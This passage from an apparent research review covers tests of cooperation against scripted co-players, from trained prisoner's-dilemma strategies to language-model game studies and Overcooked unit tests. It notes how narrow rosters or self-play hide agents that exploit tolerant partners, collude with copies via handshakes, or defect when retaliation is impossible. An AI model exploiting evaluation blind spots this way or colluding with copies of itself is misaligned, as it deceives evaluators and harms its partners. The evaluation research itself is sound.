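| Five-node neural network | trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Five-node neural network | trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS | designed by people | 2.857 | 2.573 |
| Omega TFT | designed by people | 2.841 | 2.387 |

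Without noise, trained strategies took the first eleven places, and tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions. With noise, the winner was DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), a strategy designed specifically for noisy games. Harper and colleagues attribute the lookup table's drop in rank to its short memory. When moves flip at random, the last two rounds are a confusing mix of accidents, retaliation and apologies. The level of noise also matters, since DBS did not win at 1% noise.

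Earning the most points is different from beating the most opponents. The strategy that always defects outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents but was not among the top 15 on points. None of the 15 highest scorers ever beat more than 60 opponents. Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has.

Training rewarded only points, yet the trained strategies generally cooperate and do not defect first. One of them, a version of Gambler that remembers only the last round, starts by cooperating and continues as long as both players cooperate. It cooperates 52% of the time if only the opponent defected in the last round, and 12% of the time if both did. If only it defected, it always defects again. It therefore keeps exploiting an opponent that tolerates defection, but without noise it never defects first to find out whether an opponent will tolerate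 it.

Several opponents in the training roster retaliate harshly, which Harper and colleagues suggest may partly explain why the search did not produce more exploitative strategies. They also warn that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) presents another trained strategy, which remembers two rounds and was learned by playing against classic and heuristic strategies.

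### A field of 272, most of it familiar

In their 2025 study, Knight and colleagues entered 209 library strategies and the 63 Fortran programs from 1980 in one tournament. Eleven of the top fifteen places went to strategies trained by Harper and colleagues' methods. The lookup table came first, with 2.802 points per round, and the hidden Markov model came second. The other four in the top fifteen were Omega TFT (third), the two versions of Gradual (ninth and fourteenth) and DBS (fifteenth). Borufsen's program, k42r, came sixteenth.

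The leading strategies cooperated with one another but not with lower-ranked ones, and Knight and colleagues think the leaders succeeded partly by exploiting weak entries. The winner cooperated in 75.6% of its moves, compared with 62.6% for the whole field and 82.0% for k42r.

Adding the Fortran programs provided only a weak held-out test, even though the trained strategies had not learned from that code. The 63 programs made up only 23% of the field, and most of the other opponents were already in the library during training. Some of the 63 were not new either, because the library had its own Python versions, which Knight and colleagues left out as duplicates. The first two places were the same as in a tournament without the Fortran programs, although Omega TFT rose from 12th to 3rd.

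In a better test, library strategies were added to the 1980 field one at a time, and none of them won. They included all the trained strategies that did so well in the field of 272. Some may have come a close second, but their lead in the field of 272 clearly depended on its many library opponents.

Noise also narrowed the lead. The best of the 1980 programs came fifth among the 272 strategies when each move had a 1% chance of flipping, and third when the chance was 5%.

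### When defecting raises the score

Suppose the co-player always cooperates and the match lasts 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates throughout and earns 600 points. A library strategy called Sneaky Tit For Tat cooperates twice, then keeps defecting unless the opponent defects. It earns 3 + 3 + 198 × 5 = 996 points.

An evaluator who looked only at points would conclude that Sneaky Tit For Tat is the better player. But it cooperates 1% of the time, compared with 100% for tit-for-tat, which suggests that Sneaky Tit For Tat is hostile and tit-for-tat is friendly. Tit-for-tat and its co-player also score more points together, 1,200 compared with 1,002 for Sneaky Tit For Tat and its co-player.

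The picture changes with other co-players. These results follow from the code in the Axelrod Python library:

| Co-player | Tit-for-tat: points | Tit-for-tat: cooperation | Sneaky: points | Sneaky: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 100% | 996 | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 100% | 597 | 99% |
| Grim trigger | 600 | 100% | 110 | 50% |

Sneaky Tit For Tat defects against tit-for-tat in rounds 3 and 4, then cooperates from round 5 onwards after tit-for-tat retaliates. Grim trigger responds to the same two defections by defecting for the rest of the match, while Sneaky Tit For Tat alternates between two rounds of cooperation and two of defection until the end.

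In all three matches, the agent checks whether the other player retaliates and exploits it if it does not. An evaluator who used only tit-for-tat as a co-player would see 99% cooperation and could easily miss this. Tit-for-tat's own 100% is also ambiguous, because an agent that always cooperates would produce the same figures. Telling the two apart requires a roster with a co-player that defects first.

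Whether the probing raises the total score depends on the roster. Sneaky Tit For Tat scores 396 more points than tit-for-tat against each always-cooperate co-player and 490 fewer against each grim trigger. Ignoring its small loss against tit-for-tat, it scores higher overall if there are at least about five always-cooperate co-players for every four grim triggers. Training an agent purely for points could therefore produce an exploiter with one roster and a steady cooperator with another.

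### Zero-determinant extortion

Sneaky Tit For Tat gives up when the other player retaliates, but some strategies can hold an advantage over opponents that respond. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered these "zero-determinant" strategies in 2012. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) recounts their proof that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. The strategies are named after the matrix algebra in the proof.

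Let s be such a player's average points per round in a very long match, and t the opponent's. With the usual payoffs, an extortionate strategy enforces

s − 1 = χ(t − 1), with χ > 1,

whatever the opponent does. The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. For every point the opponent gains above that level, the extortioner gains χ points.

One strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after both defected. Subtracting 1 from the two probabilities that follow the strategy's own cooperation leaves −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0, which are the expected changes in its cooperation from one round to the next. Each equals 1/26 × [(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1)] for that round. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation can't keep rising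 or falling forever. The payoff expression must therefore average zero too, which gives s − 1 = 3(t − 1), where s and t are the average payoffs of the strategy and its opponent.

The opponent earns the most against this strategy by always cooperating. It then averages 1.91 points per round, while the extortioner averages 3.73. When two such extortioners play each other, each averages only 1 point, because the equation can't hold for both at any other scores.

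This makes extortion much better at winning matches than at winning tournaments. In Harper and colleagues' standard tournament, an extortionate strategy called ZD-Extort-4 outscored about 151 of its 175 opponents but did not reach the top 15 on points. Extortion worked better against people in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where extortionate programs earned more than generous zero-determinant ones when the match was long and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. A person can learn that giving in earns more than fighting back, but grim trigger will keep defecting against an extortioner forever, even when this lowers its own score. A roster of scripts like grim trigger could therefore make extortion look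 less profitable than it is against opponents that learn.

### Programs that recognise their own kind

A program can also do well by treating certain opponents differently from the rest. In a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, report that the programs then colluded to raise one member's score, and that the team's entries took the top three places in a field of 233. If a favoured program defects while the other 59 always cooperate with it, it earns the maximum of 5 points per round against a quarter of the field. The result depended on the team being able to enter a large share of the programs, and critics objected that the prisoners in the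 original dilemma cannot communicate.

The Southampton team planned this recognition, but it can also emerge from training. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) trained finite state machines for a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, one player is selected to reproduce, with probability proportional to its total payoff, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen player. Without mutation, this continues until the whole population uses one strategy. Each training run began with equal numbers of the candidate and one of 150 library opponents, and the objective was to maximise the candidate's average chance of taking over the population.

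Two of the three machines developed a handshake without being programmed to. A handshake is an opening sequence of moves that works as a password. TF1 plays C, C, D and cooperates with an opponent that does the same, until that opponent defects. TF2 plays C, D, D against a copy of itself and then cooperates for the rest of the match, but it defects against nearly all other opponents. The third machine, which trained with 1% noise, has no handshake.

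Over 200 rounds, TF2 would cooperate in 99% of its moves with a copy of itself. An evaluator who relied on self-play would therefore rate it as highly cooperative, even though cross-play would show it to be highly uncooperative with unrelated programs. Harper and colleagues had also trained a 16-state machine on much the same library, but they trained it to maximize average payoff, and it cooperates widely. The choice of objective alone may explain the difference.

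The two objectives also produced different strengths. Knight and colleagues ran the process for pairs drawn from 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14. The machine trained for payoff was the best invader in a population of 14. On average, a single copy took over the whole population 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes.

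### Drawing the roster at random

Glynatsi and Knight tried to make their results depend less on one roster by using thousands. They drew a random number of strategies, from 3 to all 195 they had taken from the library, and ran four tournaments among them: one with fixed-length matches, one with noise, one in which a match could end after any round, and one with both noise and random endings. They repeated this 11,420 times, also varying the match length, noise level and chance of ending. To compare tournaments of different sizes, they divided each strategy's position by its number of opponents, so that 0 means first and 1 means last.

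In the standard tournaments, tit-for-tat's median position was 0.34, about a third of the way down the ranking. The trained hidden Markov model's was 0.007, and ten of the top fifteen strategies came from Harper and colleagues. Because the tournaments used random selections from the library, the trained strategies' success does not depend on one particular selection. But these strategies had been trained on the same library, so this was not a held-out test. Glynatsi and Knight say they expected the trained strategies to do well in this setting.

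The other tournament types had different winners, partly because of the ranges that the researchers chose. The chance that a round would be the last ranged from 0 to 1, so in about half of these tournaments a match lasted two rounds or fewer on average. That leaves little time for retaliation, and always defect had the second-best median position. When the chance was below 10%, trained strategies and grim trigger were among the leaders again. The noise level also ranged from 0 to 1, and above one half a strategy mostly does the opposite of what it intends. The apparent leaders in noisy tournaments ranked highly because of those cases. With noise below one half, none of Harper and colleagues' trained strategies made the top fifteen.

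Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) conclude in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* that no single strategy yet does well across such varied conditions, and look instead for properties that successful strategies share. As Knight and colleagues summarise them, a strategy should be nice when there is no noise or the match is long. It should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, retaliating quickly in short matches and forgiving more when there is noise. It can be complicated, and it should adapt to how much the others cooperate. It should also be a little envious, contrary to Axelrod's advice not to try to outscore the other player.

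If a strategy should adapt to its tournament, its cooperation rate is hard to interpret alone. In the 2020 analysis, the best predictor of success was a strategy's cooperation rate relative to the average or median in its tournament. The best rate was close to the median in standard tournaments, but only about a tenth of the median when each round could be the last. Cooperating 60% of the time may therefore be the best choice in one tournament and lose points in another.

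Random selection does not remove duplicates either. Two of the top fifteen strategies in the tournaments with random endings, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, are the same strategy under different names. Both defect until the opponent defects and then cooperate for the rest of the match. Glynatsi and Knight discovered this only after collecting the data, when they looked into why two such odd strategies had ranked so high.

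## Language models tested against fixed prisoner's dilemma strategies

Language models can play the prisoner's dilemma without special training. An evaluator describes the rules in a prompt, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. The co-player can be any strategy from Axelrod's tournaments or the Python library. Affonso's study of 25 models shows that evaluators can learn a lot this way but can easily read too much into a cooperation rate.

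The models came from seven developers and played 38 games. Affonso classes ten of these as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, and one each about a shared resource, a split restaurant bill and a crowded bar. He coded 13 co-player strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, including the five classic ones.

His prompts avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect". He labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F, drew a random pair of letters for each match and shuffled the order of the options, so that a preference for one letter or for the first option would average out. Each prompt includes the history of the match and the number of rounds, which is ten in the prisoner's dilemma.

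### Reciprocation and forgiveness

Besides each model's cooperation rate, Affonso calculated how often the model cooperated just after its co-player cooperated (reciprocation) and just after its co-player defected (forgiveness). The table shows these rates as percentages for six of the 25 models, including those with the highest and lowest cooperation rates. The last two columns cover only the ten-round games, which excludes the crowded-bar game.

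| Model | Overall cooperation | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

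Scripted co-players make models' responses easier to compare, because two models' matches against the same deterministic script are identical until the models choose differently. Two of Affonso's 13 scripts use chance, although Affonso describes them all as deterministic. One plays at random, and the other, generous tit-for-tat, forgives 10% of defections.

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its co-player defected (22.2%) than after its co-player cooperated (14.3%), so a co-player could get more cooperation from it by defecting. Its overall cooperation rate of 19.9% does not show this pattern and looks like ordinary reluctance.

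Affonso's names for these patterns are less reliable. He calls a model a "strict reciprocator" if its reciprocation rate is above 60% and its forgiveness rate is below 10%, and a "grudge-holder" if its forgiveness rate is also below 3%. He compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger. However, tit-for-tat never cooperates right after its opponent defects, so its forgiveness rate is zero and it would count as a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1 also meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

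An evaluator can tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger only after a co-player that has defected returns to cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the 13 scripts, defects in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move, so it cooperates in round 2 with anyone who cooperated in round 1. In round 3, tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

### Tit-for-tat's own cooperation rate

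Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 71.5% is hard to judge on its own, but it can be compared with tit-for-tat's rate against the same 13 scripts, because tit-for-tat's moves follow from the rules.

| Co-player | Tit-for-tat's ten moves | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, generous tit-for-tat, gradual, mirror, soft majority | CCCCCCCCCC | 10 against each |
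| Anti-mirror (does the opposite of the other player's last move) | CCDDCCDDCC | 6 |
| Random | C, then copies random moves | 5.5 on average |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | CDCDCDCDCD | 5 |
| Reverse tit-for-tat (defects first, then plays like anti-mirror) | CDDCCDDCCD | 5 |
| Always defect | CDDDDDDDDD | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates in 102.5 of 130 moves, or 79%. It always cooperates with the eight co-players that never defect first, and cooperates in 45% of its moves against the other five. Affonso does not give the first moves of mirror, anti-mirror and soft majority (which cooperates if the other player has cooperated more than half the time). The table assumes all three open with cooperation. If they opened with defection, tit-for-tat's rate would be about 70%.

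Other rules give similar cooperation rates for different reasons. Grim trigger would cooperate in 67% of its moves against this roster, even though it never cooperates again after its co-player defects. An agent that ignored its co-player and cooperated at random 79% of the time would match tit-for-tat's rate. An agent that played tit-for-tat for nine rounds and always defected in the tenth would cooperate 71.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same rate, but it cooperated in more than half of its final rounds.

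A cooperation rate alone therefore depends partly on how often the particular roster provoked the agent. It does not measure whether the agent exploits a tolerant partner, restores cooperation after it breaks down, or behaves differently when nobody can retaliate. An agent can reach 100% against this roster only by cooperating with the always-defect strategy for ten rounds, so a lower rate is not in itself a fault.

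*SODE* (2026) uses two measures that give more detail about how an agent responds to its co-player. One is the difference between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate scripts. The other is how much less likely it is to cooperate after its co-player exploited it than after both cooperated. On the second measure, tit-for-tat scores 1, the maximum, and an agent that always cooperates scores 0.

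### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10, the final round, where no co-player can punish a defection. GPT-4.1 did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of its final rounds, well above the 10–20% that Affonso gives as typical for people.

He suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but adds that they may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit the pattern, as it dropped from 60.9% to 32.2%. The averages also include games in which the selfish choice is less obvious. In the shared-resource game, for example, players keep what they take, but everyone gets nothing if the total taken exceeds 70 of the 100 units, so taking as much as possible can backfire even in the last round.

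Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 70.8% of second rounds. This drop need not reflect a sudden loss of trust, because tit-for-tat would go from 100% to 73% against the same 13 prisoner's dilemma scripts, several of which defect in round 1. Tit-for-tat would still cooperate 73% of the time in round 10, so the scripts' behaviour alone is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 4.6's later decline to 56.9%.

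### Two experiments in one ranking

Affonso's ranking combines two experiments. In one, sixteen mostly cheaper models played the fixed strategies, one another and themselves, with five matches for each combination of opponent and game. In the other, nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, with one match per combination. According to the supplement, the overall statistics pool both experiments. Each model took part in only one, so the ranking compares models that faced different sets of opponents.

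The difference in co-players matters for interpreting Affonso's comparison of Anthropic's models. He observes that the frontier models cooperate about 30 percentage points more than the cheaper Haiku models, and takes this as a sign that cooperation increases with capability. The Haiku models played against other language models, including several that almost always defect. Claude Haiku 4.5's co-players had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6's.

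Based on Affonso's figures, Haiku 4.5's overall cooperation rate would rise from 39.8% to about 52% if it kept its own reciprocation and forgiveness rates but its co-players cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's did. That would remove roughly 13 points of the 32-point gap between the models. Not all of those points are due to the roster, since a model that defects more also provokes more defection. Opus 4.6 also reciprocated more often (92.8% against 68.5%), so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the models.

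Some of his other comparisons avoid this problem. GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) and GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) were both in the larger experiment, as were Gemini 2.0 Flash (8.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%), so mixing the two designs does not explain the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google.

Small differences between frontier models mean little. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, which includes the rates of the three other frontier Claude models. The number of cooperation matches also varies, from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, although one match per combination should give every frontier model the same number. The models' averages may therefore cover somewhat different mixes of games and opponents.

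### When both players adapt

A script never changes its rule, so matches against scripts cannot show what two models will settle on when each responds to the other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied this by pairing four older open models in 50-round games. Without step-by-step reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected in nearly every round, and every pair that included it ended up in almost constant mutual defection.

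Researchers could have predicted that the larger models would stop cooperating with a defector by testing them against a set of scripts that included always defect. Scripts would not have helped them predict the outcome of another game in the study, in which two players do best by choosing the same event but prefer different ones, because a script that always chose one event would have fixed in advance which event the players could agree on. In eleven of the twelve pairings of different models, the players settled mostly on player A's favourite, whichever model was player A. That event also came first in the prompt, so the order of the options may explain the result.

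Most of the sixteen models that Affonso had play one another cooperated at least about as much with copies of themselves as with other models. A developer who tested a model only against itself would usually have overestimated its cooperation with others.

### Evolutionary tournaments with classic strategies

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) changed the mix of players according to the results. Their first six tournaments each began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies for the next phase. To get the new number of copies, the researchers multiplied the old number by the square of the strategy's score relative to the average, then rounded. A seventh tournament had three language models,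 a random player and a Bayesian program, which estimates which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best response.

The models did not know how long a match would last, but they knew the chance that it would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. This chance determines whether cooperating earns more points than defecting. The table shows the expected total points against tit-for-tat, ignoring the researchers' 30-round limit.

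| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat when the chance of the match ending after each round is below one third. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this pattern, cooperating in 85.2% of its moves when the chance was 10%, 76.8% when it was 25% and only 2.2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o Mini instead cooperated most at 75%, in 95.7% of its moves, compared with 87.6% at 10% and 87.1% at 25%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o Mini died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. The other eight survivors all played suspicious tit-for-tat.

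As the roster changed, the cooperation rate measured behaviour against a different mix of opponents. By the fourth phase of that tournament, 17 of the 24 players were Gemini, so most of Gemini's matches were against itself. The roster may also explain why all three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves in the seventh tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini recognised that it was facing more sophisticated players, but this tournament also lacked the scripts that routinely defect first.

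Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive, which overstates the results. Across the first six tournaments, the models' scores per move ranked between fourth and ninth out of twelve. The Bayesian program did better in one tournament, growing from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o Mini grew from two to three. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so an increase as small as GPT-4o Mini's could easily be luck.

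Two models appear in both this study and Affonso's, and both cooperated much more in this one. In the tournament where matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 87.6% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2%, compared with 50.3% and 28.5% in Affonso's games. Affonso used neutral letters for the moves, a known last round, ten different games and many language-model opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros labelled the moves C and D, hid the last round and used mostly classic strategies as opponents. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

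Results for Anthropic's models also differ between studies. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving player in the seventh tournament, cooperating 62.6% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. The newer Claude models that Affonso tested cooperated only 4–9% of the time after a defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's models as persistently cooperative, but Affonso found some of the lowest cooperation rates in his study among later OpenAI models. Such descriptions may hold for a particular model in a particular test, but not for all of a company's models.

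### A tournament with 240 strategies

Singh used a much larger roster of 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pairing ran with 20 random seeds. The study reports that language models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies. They mostly settled into cooperation with cooperative opponents and defected against hostile ones, but did less well against adaptive ones.

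These results are hard to use. Singh does not name the models, so nobody can repeat the test or compare the results with Affonso's. Singh also relies partly on the number of wins, which is a poor measure of cooperation because tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Finally, Singh tried several prompts and used the one that gave the most consistent results, so the published results do not show how much the wording matters.

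Singh also switched the co-player's strategy in the middle of a match, a simple way to make scripted co-players less predictable. Language models took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for ten human participants. The abstract accordingly says that models rival or surpass people at adapting, but the introduction says that models are worse. The paper also concludes that people cooperated more than models after the switch, but its table shows cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for models.

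The payoffs in that table are also inconsistent. According to the table, the models cooperated in 81.4% of their moves against a fixed strategy and earned 4.25. If this means points per round, it is impossible, because a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5, so the average could be at most about 3.4. The larger roster therefore adds little to what Affonso's 13 strategies show.

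### Do models recognise the game and the strategies?

Language models learn from textbooks and research papers that describe the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat at length. A model could do well in these tests by recalling the standard advice for a game it recognises, yet behave differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

Models seem to recognise the game even without its usual wording. Affonso's prompts labelled the choices only with letters, but the sample answers he prints mention defection and dominant strategies. The prompts still used the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

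Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 written explanations of moves, some of which mention tit-for-tat. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini explained one of its rare cooperative moves by recommending tit-for-tat, which it called nice, retaliatory and forgiving, much as Axelrod does. It had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33, so it applied the textbook advice to a match too short for the strategy.

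Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning and not just remembering. The models faced random endings and unfamiliar opponents, and they played differently from one another even though they had presumably all learned from the same literature. This is good evidence that they weren't replaying memorised games, but a model could still have recognised the prisoner's dilemma and chosen which standard advice to follow.

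Some prompts make it impossible to test whether a model recognizes a strategy. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), for example, prompts the model to consider strategies like tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect, so a model that names one of them may only be repeating the prompt.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tested recognition more directly. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripts, without naming the game or the scripts, though the options were still called Cooperate and Defect. Before and after the model reasoned about each move, they asked it to choose which of the five strategies it was facing from a multiple-choice list. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

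| Co-player | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34% | 94% |
| Always cooperate | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27% | 83% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71% | 35% |
| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 41% | 88% |

The model identified the two simplest strategies well and the others poorly. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. Grim trigger looks exactly like always cooperate until someone defects. After that it looks like always defect, especially because the model saw only the last ten rounds. The question listed the possible answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have come up with the names on its own.

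Once the model had identified the always-cooperate strategy, it exploited it, defecting with an average probability of 98% in the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it often mistook retaliation for constant defection, and its probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. Both results would appear as low cooperation rates, even though only the first came from identifying the co-player correctly.

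Rewording the game can also change a model's moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had each of their four models play a copy of itself in increasingly disguised versions of the prisoner's dilemma and asked for a move without any reasoning. The table shows player A's cooperation rate.

| Version of the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
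| Describes it as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also changes the payoff numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Also calls the moves Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The incentives are the same in every row because the new payoffs are double the old ones plus one. The three larger models almost always cooperated when they saw the words Cooperate and Defect, but they cooperated only about half the time or less without those words. Llama-3-8B reacted more to the name of the game. It defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated much more when it did not. When the larger models reasoned step by step before choosing, they mostly defected even in the named game, so the effect of the words may be much weaker in models that reason.

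According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story around a game, such as whether the prompt described a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship.

Researchers can also test whether a model responds to incentives by changing them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which cooperating earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Models without built-in reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time. Even a selfish player would always cooperate in that game, so a low cooperation rate can mean that a model has not worked out the payoffs, rather than that it is selfish.

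The evidence on recognition is limited, consisting mainly of selected explanations, a multiple-choice test of one fairly small model, and a relabelling test in which older models played themselves. Affonso planned to test cover stories but did not run those tests at scale. A better test would keep the script and payoffs fixed and change only the wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a design, with four scripts, ten rounds and 30 simulations for each version of the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the same four scripts and payoffs.

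Even in this design, the scoring can affect the cooperation rate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* records a defection when its software cannot read a model's answer after one retry, whereas Affonso leaves unreadable answers out. Under the first rule, a new prompt wording that only made a model's answers harder to read would appear to make the model less cooperative.

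## Scripted partners and hand-written test situations in Overcooked

An Overcooked partner is harder to script than a prisoner's dilemma strategy, because it has to walk around a kitchen, carry things and avoid the other cook. Researchers have simplified the task in two ways. Knott and colleagues wrote short situations in which the partner does one simple thing, such as standing still, and the agent has one obviously right response. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses scripted partners that play whole games but have one fixed habit, such as putting only tomatoes into the pots.

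### Short tests with an obvious answer

Programmers check software with unit tests, which pair an unusual input with the output that a correct program should give. Knott and colleagues applied this method to Overcooked agents trained with reinforcement learning and sorted their tests into three categories.

| Category | Situation | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| State robustness | A finished soup stands on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
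| State robustness | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State robustness | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State robustness | The agent starts in an unlikely place, or the counters hold an unlikely number of objects | Carry on as normal |
| Agent robustness | The partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter instead |
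| Agent robustness | Both cooks hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Agent robustness | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent robustness with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

In a state robustness test, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In an agent robustness test, the right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current state of the kitchen. The memory tests are meant to require the agent to use the history of the game, because at any one moment a cook who has stopped playing looks the same as a cook who is about to move.

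The researchers listed situations for each category and turned each one into a concrete position where the right response would be obvious to a person. They then watched trained agents and played with them to find weaknesses they had missed. They dropped situations with more than one reasonable response, such as when the partner's hands are empty and the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish. This keeps the scoring simple, but it excludes the situations where two cooks who don't know each other most need to coordinate. The tests therefore measure basic competence more than the ability to divide up work.

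An agent passes a test if it does the expected thing within a time limit. Each test has several versions with slightly different positions, because a learned agent's behaviour can depend on details that should not matter. Knott and colleagues ran 50 trials per test and scored the agent by the average share of trials it passed. They had developed the method on Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, so they designed four new kitchens for the main experiments to avoid fitting the tests to the old ones.

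No trained agent scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers also ran a hand-designed planning program at its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the state robustness tests, 95% of the agent robustness tests and 75% of the memory tests. They had not expected it to do well on the memory tests, because it keeps no record of the game except to make random moves when it gets stuck. An agent that always does the next useful task will do an idle partner's work without detecting that the partner is idle, which may explain the 75%. Passing a memory test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has identified what kind of partner it has.

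The same team designed the planner and decided which responses were right, so the planner had some advantage. Each trained agent learned to play in only one kitchen. The agents also date from 2021, so the 65% ceiling reflects the methods of that time.

### Many partners from one program

Knott and colleagues built the planner mainly as a stand-in for a human partner. At every step it lists the available tasks, such as putting an onion in the pot or delivering a soup, picks one, and then chooses a move towards it. Adjustable settings control both choices, so the same code can produce many different partners. The table shows the main settings and the values the researchers used for a varied set of partners they picked by hand.

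| Setting | What it controls | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | How far down the task list it plans | 1 to 4 |
| Greed | Chance of simply taking the top task instead of planning for both cooks | 0 to 1 |
| Attention to the partner | Chance of crossing off a task that the partner seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence | Chance of keeping its current goal at each step | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Chance of doing nothing in a step | Within 0.2 of a value fitted to people, which averaged 0.6 |
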